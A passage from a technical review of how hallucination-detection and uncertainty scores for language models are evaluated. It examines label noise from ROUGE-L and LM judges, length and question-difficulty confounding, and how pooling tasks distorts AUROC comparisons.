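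Santilli and colleagues derive a longer form of this equation, but two points in their paper can mislead. They call u the "TPR", or true positive rate, which normally means the share of truly right answers that are labeled "right". But u is a predictive value, so it also depends on how many answers are wrong. Their main text also calls the measured AUROC in this case "unbiased", although by their own formula it is biased toward 0.5 unless the labels are perfect or the method is no better than chance.

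The difference between the two rates matters in practice. Suppose a correctness function mislabels 10 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

| Answers truly wrong | u | v | A true 0.80 becomes | A true 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the last row, 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The function labels 90 of these wrong, along with 90 of the 900 right answers, so half of the answers it labels wrong are actually right. Anyone who took "TPR" in its usual sense would put 0.9 into the formula in every row and always get 0.74. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, A(1 − 2p) + p for an error rate of p, which also yields 0.74 but assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

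The two methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 in the last one, so an evaluator needs more answers to detect it. Comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable, because the same method with the same true AUROC can score 0.74 on a hard benchmark and 0.65 on an easy one.

### Labelling errors that are related to the score

Marking errors that are related to an uncertainty score can change how it ranks against other scores. Suppose 500 answers are right and 500 are wrong, and a word-overlap rule mistakenly rejects the 100 longest right answers. Score X is unrelated to these mistakes. Score Y rises with length, so it ranks the 100 rejected answers above the 400 accepted ones.

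| Share of pairs in which | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer outranks an accepted right one | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| a wrong answer outranks a rejected right one | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| a rejected right answer outranks an accepted one | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **True AUROC** | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| **Measured AUROC** | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The true AUROC weights the first two rows by 400 and 100. The measured AUROC weights the first and third by 500 and 100, because the answers marked wrong include 500 wrong ones and 100 right ones. This raises Y's AUROC in two ways. The long right answers that Y ranked too high no longer count as right, and their high scores now count as correct rankings. Both effects would lower the AUROC of a score that falls with length.

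Length is only one property that could affect both an answer's uncertainty score and its correctness score. Santilli and colleagues point out that rare words could also raise the uncertainty score and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

### Word overlap compared with an LM judge

Janiak and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled each answer twice, once by ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The largest differences came from Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers. In the table, EigenScore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across ten sampled answers, and effective rank measures how many dimensions an answer's representations occupy. The last column divides each method's distance from 0.5 under the judge by its distance under ROUGE-L.

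| Score | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, LM judge | Distance from 0.5 that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 31% |
| effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 42% |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 45% |
| perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 24% |
| semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 68% |
| length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 67% |

If the errors in both sets of labels were independent of the scores, the last column would show the same percentage in every row, apart from sampling noise. The percentages range from 24 to 68, so at least one set has errors related to the scores. It is probably the ROUGE-L set, because answer length ranks first under ROUGE-L. Semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first when the judge labels the answers instead.

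ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8 per cent of these answers, while the judge accepted 39.0 per cent, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. According to the paper, ROUGE-L's most frequent error was rejecting a correct answer for its extra words. ROUGE-L can also accept a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", which passes with a score of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". Rejecting long correct answers and accepting short wrong ones both favour uncertainty scores that rise with length.

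Adding five short example answers to the prompt reduced the problem by making the model's answers more like the references. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open rose from 7.8 to 20.9 per cent when marked by ROUGE-L, but fell slightly, from 39.0 to 35.8 per cent, when marked by the judge.

Three annotators also marked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 74 per cent of the judge's "wrong" labels but only 40 per cent of ROUGE-L's. The judge's labels therefore contain errors too, but these figures don't describe the benchmark as a whole, because the researchers chose many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed.

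Janiak and colleagues describe perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as 45.9 per cent, but they divide by the lower number. Relative to the starting value, the fall is 31 per cent.

The direction of the score is also in doubt. Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, and ROUGE-L labels long answers wrong. This would tend to push perplexity's AUROC below 0.5, but none of the paper's AUROCs is that low. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.664 for perplexity. This area is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged as the threshold falls. With 92 per cent of the answers labelled wrong, even the worst possible ranking would have an area of about 0.78. The researchers therefore probably reversed scores whose AUROC came out below 0.5. If so, *low* perplexity predicted a "wrong" label, and perplexity used in the normal direction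 would have had an AUROC of 0.148.

### Correlations with length and the repetition experiment

Janiak and colleagues also report how strongly each score correlates with response length.

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| length-normalised entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |

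Perplexity rises with length for one model and falls for the other, so the direction of a method's length bias can differ between models. The researchers suggest that methods whose scores correlate strongly with length may mainly detect length. The correlations alone can't establish this, because any accurate score will correlate with length to some extent if wrong answers really are longer.

To show that superficial changes can affect a ROUGE-based evaluation, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any content.

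| Extra repetitions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

The paper doesn't name the uncertainty score behind these AUROCs. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results, but the starting value for SQuAD, 0.842, doesn't match perplexity's 0.516 or any other score's value there. So the experiment can't show how vulnerable any particular method is.

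The way ROUGE-L is calculated suggests why the AUROC rises. With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.3, a correct answer is marked right if it has at most five words. Repeating the answer once doubles its length, so only answers that started with one or two words are still marked right. After two repetitions, only one-word answers are. The label "right" then mostly identifies very short answers, so any score related to length can predict it.

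### Choosing a correctness function to suit a method

A researcher who wants a new method to look good could try several correctness functions and report the best result. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this would help. They compared fourteen uncertainty scores on CoQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA and counted how often each came in the top three. They did this once averaging over several LM judges, as a reference, and once using whichever correctness function most favoured the score.

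| Score | In top three, averaged judges | In top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| negative log-probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| answer length | 31% | 56% |
| perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |

A score picked at random would rank in the top three 21 per cent of the time. Perplexity ranks there less often than that when judges are averaged, but much more often under the most favourable correctness function. The experiment shows that selective reporting could make even answer length look like a leading method, but it doesn't measure how often researchers report selectively.

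Some of the disagreement between functions comes from their standard implementations. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and returns zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared sequences of up to four words, and returns zero if either text has fewer than four. Most references in these datasets have one or two words, and a one-word answer scores zero even if it matches the reference exactly. ROUGE-2 and BLEU can therefore penalise short answers, while ROUGE-L F1 penalises long ones.

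### Averaging over several judges

An LM judge can label the same answer differently when an evaluator changes the judge's model or prompt, or runs it again. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose collecting labels from several judges, computing an AUROC for each judge and averaging them. Their judges came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and two levels of randomness. The judge calls for all the experiments cost about $40.

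With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, which corresponds to a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.08. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The halving was guaranteed because the judges were drawn at random with replacement, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. It doesn't show that averaging removes a bias shared by all the judges. The spread for a single method also overstates the uncertainty about a ranking, since a lenient or strict judge may shift every method's AUROC in the same direction.

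Averaging AUROCs across judges also doesn't remove the bias toward 0.5. If a method has a true AUROC of 0.80, half the answers are right, and three judges each mislabel a random 10 per cent, each judge gives an AUROC of 0.74 on average, and so does the average of the three. If the evaluator takes a majority vote on each answer, the error rate falls to 2.8 per cent and the AUROC rises to 0.78. The vote works this well only if the judges make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they see the same faulty reference.

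Disagreement among the judges makes faulty references easy to find. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the fifteen TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement and found that most had obvious labelling problems. In one, the question was what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "(Wild) cat".

Tasks with an exact test of correctness avoid these problems. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems marked by unit tests and writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as constraints on the wording. On the writing tasks, most judges' marks led to a different ranking of the uncertainty methods than the exact test did. Only the largest judges produced a similar ranking, and only when the prompt presented the reference as an example instead of the expected answer. A judge that works well for short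 factual questions may therefore fail on other tasks.

### Why length ranks last in one study and competes in another

Santilli and colleagues found that length alone ranked last under the LM judges, while Janiak and colleagues concluded that it can match or exceed sophisticated methods. The table gives the average AUROCs behind Janiak and colleagues' conclusion, using the LM judge's labels.

| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
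|---|---|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| length of one answer | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| average length of ten answers | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| spread of the ten lengths | 0.675 | 0.751 | 0.530 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beats all three length measures in every column, but in the twelve separate combinations of model, prompt and dataset, average length beats it once and ties with it once. The length of a single answer ranks between fourth and eighth of the nine scores in the study. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, especially since a score can rank last and still have an AUROC well above 0.5.

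The studies also measured different things.

| | Santilli and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | one brief but complete sentence | as briefly as possible |
| SQuAD passage | included | left out |
| Extra dataset | SimpleQA | none |
| LM judge | Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore | GPT-4o-mini |
| Length measures | one answer | one answer, and the average and spread over ten |
| Refusals | wrong | wrong |

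The average and spread of ten answers' lengths reflect how much the model's answers vary, which a single answer can't show. The two studies also compared length with different methods. Santilli and colleagues included probes trained on correctness labels, while Janiak and colleagues included some weak scores that length could easily beat.

The prompt probably affects how much right and wrong answers differ in length. Their lengths are likely to be similar when a model has to write one sentence, but a model that can answer in one word may do so when it is right and write much more when it is wrong. Janiak and colleagues tested several prompts, apparently with Mistral on TriviaQA. When they asked for brevity, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. With no instruction about length, wrong answers were 35 per cent longer, and with a request for detail the averages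 were nearly equal. A limit on output length may have contributed to the last result, because most of the detailed answers were almost the same length.

Accuracy in the same test fell from 70 per cent with the brief prompt to 60 per cent with the detailed one. The paper concludes in its main text that length contributes to errors, but says in an appendix that length isn't a direct cause. Accuracy could also have fallen because a long answer gives the judge more statements to object to.

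Refusals could account for much of how well length predicts wrong answers with Llama, but not with Mistral. Both studies count a refusal as wrong, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a one-word answer, though about as long as a full-sentence answer. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open, and these refusals made up about 27 per cent of its wrong answers. If every refusal was longer than every right answer, excluding the refusals would lower the AUROC of length from 0.69 to 0.57. Mistral refused only 117 of these questions, so the same calculation lowers its AUROC only from 0.66 to 0.65.

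None of the experiments varies these features one at a time, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The length baselines do depend on the prompt, so a result for brief answers may not hold for sentences or essays.

### How much length bias an LM judge could have

An LM judge gives better labels than word overlap in these experiments, but even a small length bias in the judge can affect the results. Suppose 800 answers are right and 200 are wrong, with half of each group short and half long, so length is unrelated to correctness. A judge marks all the wrong answers as wrong, but also marks 2 per cent of the short right answers and 10 per cent of the long ones as wrong. Its labels are accurate for 95 per cent of answers. Using only whether an answer is short or long as the score gives an AUROC of 0.54 against the judge's labels, compared with 0.50 against the true labels.

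High agreement with people is therefore not enough, and the evaluator also needs to compare the judge's error rates at different lengths, separately for right and wrong answers. Santilli and colleagues plotted AlignScore and the prompted judge's labels against length for answers on which all four annotators agreed, and saw no dependence on length. This is encouraging, but leaving out the disputed answers may have removed the cases where a bias would be most visible. The sample was also small. Even if 225 of the 450 answers were right and split evenly by length, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points between error rates near 5 per cent could go unnoticed. All the answers came from a prompt that asked for one sentence, so the results provide little evidence about long responses.

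Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Janiak and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4.1 using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.85 to 0.94 on their three datasets. It was 0.71 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and they dropped that dataset. Two models from the same company may share a bias toward short or long answers, which a high kappa wouldn't reveal.

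AlignScore shows the risk of relying on one validation. Santilli and colleagues found it among the correctness functions closest to human marking, but when Ielanskyi and colleagues used it, it ranked the uncertainty methods differently from every other correctness function. They used a small version with default settings, and think that adjusting it might have improved the agreement.

A judge and an uncertainty method can share biases other than length. If the same model states its confidence and later marks the answer, it may make the same mistake both times. Santilli and colleagues note that this could inflate the method's AUROC, and that vocabulary or writing style might influence both a judge and a stated confidence. An evaluator can reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by choosing a judge from a different model family.

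*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, with three sets of deliberately noisy labels. The chance of a labeling error in these sets depends on the example, and the paper reports that label noise makes detection worse. An evaluator could build a similar set in which the chance of a labeling error depends on response length, and see how large the bias must be before the ranking of methods changes.

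## Re-analyses that separate answers by question or by task

Several 2026 studies regroup saved outputs by question or by task, changing which answers are compared but not their labels. They do this to measure how much of a pooled AUROC comes from separating hard questions from easy ones.

A question's difficulty for a given model is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong. Difficulty is a confounder because hard questions lead to more wrong answers and often raise the uncertainty score of every attempt, including the right ones. Difficulty is also correlated with length, so adjusting for length removes only part of the effect of difficulty.

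### Why one answer per question is not enough

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the easy question and one on the hard question. All ten answers to the easy question have the same low uncertainty score, and all ten to the hard question have the same high score.

The ten wrong and ten right answers make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a wrong answer to the hard question ranks above a right answer to the easy one. One pair is in the wrong order, and the other 18 are ties between answers to the same question. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5. The score would help a user decide which question to check, but not which of its ten answers to trust.

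The within-question figure requires both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. An evaluator with only one answer per question can't compute it, however many questions there are.

Sampling several answers to a question allows comparisons within that question only if the evaluator labels and scores each answer. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, sampled six answers to every question but graded only the most common one, so their main comparison still has one label per question. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong also provide no within-question pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

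With one answer per question, difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. If the questions' error rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a score equal to each question's error rate would have an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, even though it would be the same for every answer to a given question.

An evaluator can measure how much an uncertainty score adds to a prediction made from the question alone. Bulut did this for two small models on school competition mathematics. The baseline predicted whether an attempt would succeed from the problem's rated difficulty, its topic, five counts taken from its text and the identity of the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the attempt, such as average entropy, raised the AUROC to 0.85. But the test had only 33 attempts, and the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.05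 to 0.17, so a useful gain remains possible.

### Same-question and different-question pairs in five models

Zhou and colleagues sampled an average of 512 answers per question from five open models that reason at length before answering. The questions came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared four scores based on token probabilities. One was the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the whole answer. A small gap indicates uncertainty.

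The table gives the AUROC of the logit gap for pairs of answers to the same question, pairs of answers to different questions, and all pairs.

| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |

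On average, about 99 per cent of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled figure is almost the same as the different-question figure. The pooled column alone does not show that the score was close to useless for choosing between answers from Gemma 4-26B.

An entropy-based score had a pooled AUROC of 0.736 for Qwen3-8B, but 0.482 when comparing only answers to the same question. For Gemma 4-26B, the within-question AUROC was 0.422, so when that model answered the same question several times, its more confident answers were more often wrong.

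Evaluating answers within each question instead of pooling them lowered the results much more than it changed the ranking of the uncertainty measures. Averaged over the models and datasets, the logit gap and a similar measure called self-certainty ranked highest both within questions (0.58) and pooled (0.80). Entropy and the probability of the top token scored lower, at 0.51 within questions and about 0.70 pooled. All four measures are computed from the same token probabilities, so question difficulty may inflate their pooled results by similar amounts. The ranking could change more if the comparison also included probes or stated confidence.

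The within-question figure also depends on how the evaluator weights the questions. The figures in the table weight every pair equally, as the stratified Mann-Whitney estimate does, which gives more weight to questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. When Zhou and colleagues instead weighted every question equally, the logit gap's value rose from 0.498 to 0.568 for Gemma 4-26B, and its average over the five models rose from 0.583 to 0.615.

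Questions that a model always or never gets right account for part of the difference. They are the easiest to tell apart by difficulty, but a within-question comparison excludes them because it needs both right and wrong answers. To measure their effect, Zhou and colleagues drew pairs of questions with different error rates and checked how often the harder one had the higher average uncertainty. The logit gap ordered 74 per cent of these pairs correctly. After they removed the model-question combinations that lacked either right or wrong answers, about a third of the total, it ordered 67 per cent correctly.

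This was still above the within-question value of 0.615, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.007 to 0.112. The comparison also slightly favours difficulty, because an average over many answers is less noisy than the score of one answer. There is strong evidence that the logit gap tracks difficulty, but it is less clear how much better it tracks difficulty than it separates answers on questions of intermediate difficulty.

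A score that mostly tracks difficulty can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of answering a question by majority vote. One always sampled 256 answers. The other stopped early if 32 answers had a high enough logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, so easy questions got fewer samples. Stopping early cut the number of generated tokens by 82 per cent and lowered accuracy only from 78.7 to 78.4 per cent.

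They then gave more weight to votes from answers with a larger logit gap over the last 500 tokens, which uses differences between answers to the same question. Accuracy rose to 79.5 per cent, with gains for four of the five models. Information about difficulty therefore saved most of the computation, while the weaker information about individual answers added about one percentage point of accuracy.

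### A prediction made after four tokens

Some researchers have reported that a probe can predict whether a long solution will succeed from the model's internal activations near the start of the solution. To find out how much of this prediction could reflect the problem's difficulty, Bulut built a predictor that scores each attempt by the share of *other* attempts at the same problem that succeeded, without using the question or the solution.

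This predictor had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Published probes have AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. For 92 per cent of the problems, the predictor used only one other attempt. If it had done so for every problem, an AUROC of 0.873 would mean that the other attempt failed about 75 percentage points more often when the first attempt failed than when it succeeded. The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA-Diamond with a different model.

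This predictor needs to know which of the other attempts were right, so it can serve as a benchmark for other scores but not as a usable uncertainty method. It may also reflect labelling errors, because a faulty reference answer, like the damaged TriviaQA entry described earlier, can cause every attempt at a question to be marked wrong and make the question look difficult.

Within a question, the predictor also rates every wrong attempt as more likely to be right than every right one. Suppose three of eight attempts are right. A right attempt scores 2/7, because two of the other seven are right, while a wrong attempt scores 3/7. The within-question AUROC is therefore 0. An evaluator should compare the within-question AUROC of other scores with 0.5, the value for a score that is constant within a question.

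Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes on public data, using 256 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 128 mathematics problems. The pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The within-problem test used all the solutions to 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
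| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-problem column weights each problem by its number of failures, so its values are areas under the AROC with the problem as the covariate. At four tokens, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting by pairs instead gives 0.515, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562.

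The two columns come from different sets of answers. The pooled figures use eight solutions to each of the 128 problems, so the drop from 0.849 to 0.496 doesn't come only from changing the pairs. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the drop, though, because the 22 problems contain 94 per cent of failures and 84 per cent of same-problem pairs.

The fall in the pooled column suggests that the activations initially contain information about the problem, which fades as the solution continues. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend: the logit gap became a better guide to difficulty over roughly the first 1,000 tokens. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the probe uses only the activations at the last four tokens, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged over every token generated so far, which reduces noise as the answer gets longer.

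A probe trained on pooled data might miss information about individual attempts, so Bulut also trained probes to separate successes from failures within problems. A probe tested on new problems reached an AUROC of only 0.556, after 32 tokens. Probes trained separately for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens.

These three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they get about 4 per cent of the weight in the failure-weighted average, compared with 14 per cent if all problems were weighted equally. A low average can therefore hide a few questions on which a score works well, particularly if failures on those questions are rare.

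The experiment covers one small model and one subject. Bulut also had to recompute the activations with a compressed copy of the model, whose most likely next token matched the saved text 91 per cent of the time. The result shows that a pooled AUROC of 0.85 is possible without measurable information about the attempt, but other probes may have such information, especially those applied after the model has written an intermediate answer.

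### Answers by different models to the same question

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) report a positive within-question result in *Pinocchio*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, also called Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Its input was the text of the question and answer, plus the names of the benchmark and of the model that wrote the answer. They trained it on 32,419 answers by seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks. Its pooled AUROC was 0.863 on 1,953 answers to new questions.

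To hold difficulty fixed, they kept only the 397 test questions that at least one of the seven models answered correctly and at least one answered incorrectly. These questions had 2,389 answers, about six each. Pinocchio's average within-question AUROC was 0.726. The pooled AUROC on the same answers was 0.742, well below 0.863, probably because the selection removed questions that every model got right or every model got wrong. Zhou and colleagues' figures for difficulty fell for the same reason.

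Hayes and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the answers to each question, which kept each question's number of correct answers the same. The real pooled AUROC was higher than in every shuffled version, so question difficulty alone can't explain the result.

Differences between the models that wrote the answers might explain some of it. Each question's answers came from different models, and the seven used ranged from small, cheap ones to some of the strongest available. A score that only separated stronger models from weaker ones would do better than 0.5 within questions without detecting any particular mistake. This couldn't happen in the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Bulut, where all the answers to a question came from the same model.

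Hayes and colleagues partly tested whether Pinocchio relies on which model wrote an answer by pairing each answer with the names of other models. The AUROC was still 0.705, so Pinocchio doesn't rely mainly on the name it is given. But models also differ in style, which stays the same when the name changes. Ranking each question's answers by the overall accuracy of the models that wrote them would give a baseline for how much authorship could contribute.

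When the question was left blank, Pinocchio's AUROC fell only from 0.863 to 0.805. This result has also been offered as evidence that Pinocchio uses the answer, but it is weaker evidence than the within-question test, because an answer often reveals what the question was about and therefore how difficult it was likely to be.

Pinocchio's result also comes from a different kind of score than the others. The logit gap summarises the probabilities that the answering model computed, whereas Pinocchio was trained on thousands of labelled examples and can assess the content of an answer. Its 0.726 therefore doesn't imply that token probabilities would do as well on the same questions.

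### Length within a question

Answers to the same question can still differ in length. In two of the three problems where Bulut's separate probes worked, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. A probe could detect the missing reasoning from the opening tokens. In the third problem, right and wrong solutions had similar lengths, so length can't explain that result.

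Zhou and colleagues found that models predict digits, mathematical symbols and formatting more confidently than ordinary words. An answer with more formulas therefore tends to have a larger average logit gap, whether or not it is right. Giving words, digits, symbols and formatting equal weight in the average raised the within-question AUROC for four of the five models, but only by 0.01 to 0.02.

Hayes and colleagues report that length alone had an AUROC of 0.566, compared with Pinocchio's 0.863. Both figures are pooled across questions, so they don't show how well length would separate answers to the same question. Length could do better within questions than across them if, for example, long answers are normal on some benchmarks but a sign of trouble on others.

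The shortage of comparable answers described earlier makes it hard to adjust for question and length together. Even with 256 answers, a question with only 17 failures, like one of Bulut's three questions, has too few failures for a comparison at each length.

Saved answers also can't show whether writing more causes errors or whether a model writes more when a question is difficult for it. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes answer length, like the earlier test of brief and detailed prompts.

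### What the name of the benchmark reveals

Many evaluations pool answers from several tasks, which can have very different error rates. In Hayes and colleagues' test set, accuracy ranged from 17 per cent on one benchmark to 88 per cent on another. They report each benchmark's size and accuracy, which is enough to calculate the AUROC of a score based only on which benchmark a question came from.

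| Score | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| response length | 0.57 |
| stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.64 |
| stated confidence and length combined | 0.65 |
| accuracy of the benchmark, calculated | 0.75 |
| Pinocchio | 0.86 |

Scoring every answer from a benchmark with that benchmark's accuracy still beats stated confidence by about 0.1. The calculation slightly overstates this advantage because it uses accuracies from the test set itself, but the effect should be small with about 100 answers per benchmark.

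Only 4 per cent of the pairs in this test set compare answers from the same benchmark. Averaging Pinocchio's within-benchmark AUROCs, weighted by the number of wrong answers in each benchmark, gives an adjusted value of 0.81. The unweighted average is 0.79. Most of Pinocchio's accuracy therefore remains after adjusting for the benchmark.

The comparison with stated confidence favors Pinocchio, because Pinocchio receives the name of the benchmark and the stated confidence scores don't use it. Without the names of the benchmark and the model, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.813, still much higher than the others but by a smaller margin. A fairer test would combine each baseline with the benchmark's accuracy.

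### Averaging over tasks instead of pooling them

Ghinassi and colleagues tested uncertainty scores for models that accept sound and images as well as text, on a benchmark with four parts: audio questions, visual questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended questions that combine the two. They report the plain average of the four parts' AUROCs because they consider pooled AUROC unreliable when the parts differ this much.

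The choice changes which method ranks first. For answers from the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, the table compares self-probing, a form of stated confidence, with Ghinassi and colleagues' chain score. The chain score adjusts the agreement among six sampled answers according to how well their reasoning steps fit together and match the inputs.

| Part of the benchmark | Test questions | Self-probing | Chain score |
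|---|---|---|---|
| audio | 800 | 0.694 | 0.737 |
| multiple choice | 800 | 0.633 | 0.551 |
| open-ended | 200 | 0.593 | 0.670 |
| visual | 1,184 | 0.705 | 0.684 |
| **Plain average** | | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| **Average weighted by questions** | | 0.675 | 0.661 |
| **Pooled** | 2,984 | 0.698 | 0.645 |

Each score does better on two parts, so this isn't a Simpson's reversal. The chain score leads in the unweighted average only because the 200 open-ended questions count as much as the 1,184 visual ones. Self-probing leads in the weighted average, which is calculated from the published figures and doesn't compare answers from different parts.

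Pooling then widens the gap by raising self-probing above its weighted average and lowering the chain score below its own. One likely reason is that self-probing produces a stated probability, which has the same meaning in every part, whereas Ghinassi and colleagues fit the chain score separately in each part. A chain score of 0.6 on an audio question therefore may not be comparable with 0.6 on a visual one.

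Pooling can also hide a score's failure on one task. With answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreement among the six samples had a pooled AUROC of 0.60 but an AUROC of 0.45 on audio questions, where answers with greater agreement were wrong more often. The plain average across tasks, 0.59, also hides this failure. An evaluator needs to report each task's AUROC alongside any summary.

In the same study, Ghinassi and colleagues tested whether one uncertainty score adds anything to another by stratifying questions by how many of the six answers agreed. Within each group, agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones. On visual questions with Gemini, the AUROC of one of their reasoning scores fell from 0.73 to 0.58, so most of its apparent accuracy came from agreement.

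### An audit of 35 methods on four tasks

Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for Simpson's reversals in a much larger set of comparisons. They used LM-Polygraph's saved outputs from Stable LM 2 12B, an older model without instruction tuning, on 11,019 questions. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice on academic subjects), CoQA (questions about a story), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. For each of the 595 possible pairs of 35 uncertainty scores, they calculated exactly whether any mix of the four tasks would reverse the order of the two pooled AUROCs.

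They divided the questions into two halves, used one to choose which method and which mixes to test, and checked the results on the other. In that second half, there were 239 pairs of methods in which one beat the other on all four tasks. In 66 of these pairs (28 per cent), the losing method had the higher pooled AUROC for at least one mix.

One example probably involves length. Sequence probability beat a score based on the agreement of sampled answers on each of the four tasks, and it led by 0.080 when the tasks were mixed in equal shares. It lost by 0.079 when the mix was half GSM8K and half TriviaQA. These two tasks have similar error rates, 45 and 43 per cent, so knowing the task hardly helps predict errors.

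GSM8K answers contain worked solutions, while TriviaQA answers are short. The long solutions would tend to have lower sequence probability and so be scored as more uncertain, even when they are right. About half of the pairs in this mix compare answers from different tasks, and a score that orders those pairs mainly by length does no better than chance on them. The score therefore looks worse on the mix than it does within either task, which is noncollapsibility without much confounding.

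The reversal doesn't require an extreme mix of tasks. When the tasks started with equal weights, shifting 13 per cent of the weight between them was enough to put sequence probability behind by 0.01 in the first half of the data, while the second half needed a shift of 17 per cent.

### Aligning the scores within each task

Movahhedrad and colleagues then replaced each score with its rank within the task. They tried ranking it against all the task's answers and against only the correct ones.

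| Scores | One method wins all four tasks | Reversed by some mix |
|---|---|---|
| original | 239 | 66 |
| ranked among all answers | 239 | 0 |
| ranked among right answers | 239 | 1 |

The step in the last row is the closest to the AROC because its ranks are equivalent to placement values. If the alignment were exact, the right answers in every task would have the same distribution of ranks, and the pooled AUROC would equal the area under the AROC with the task as the covariate. A method with the highest AUROC in every task would then also have the highest pooled AUROC.

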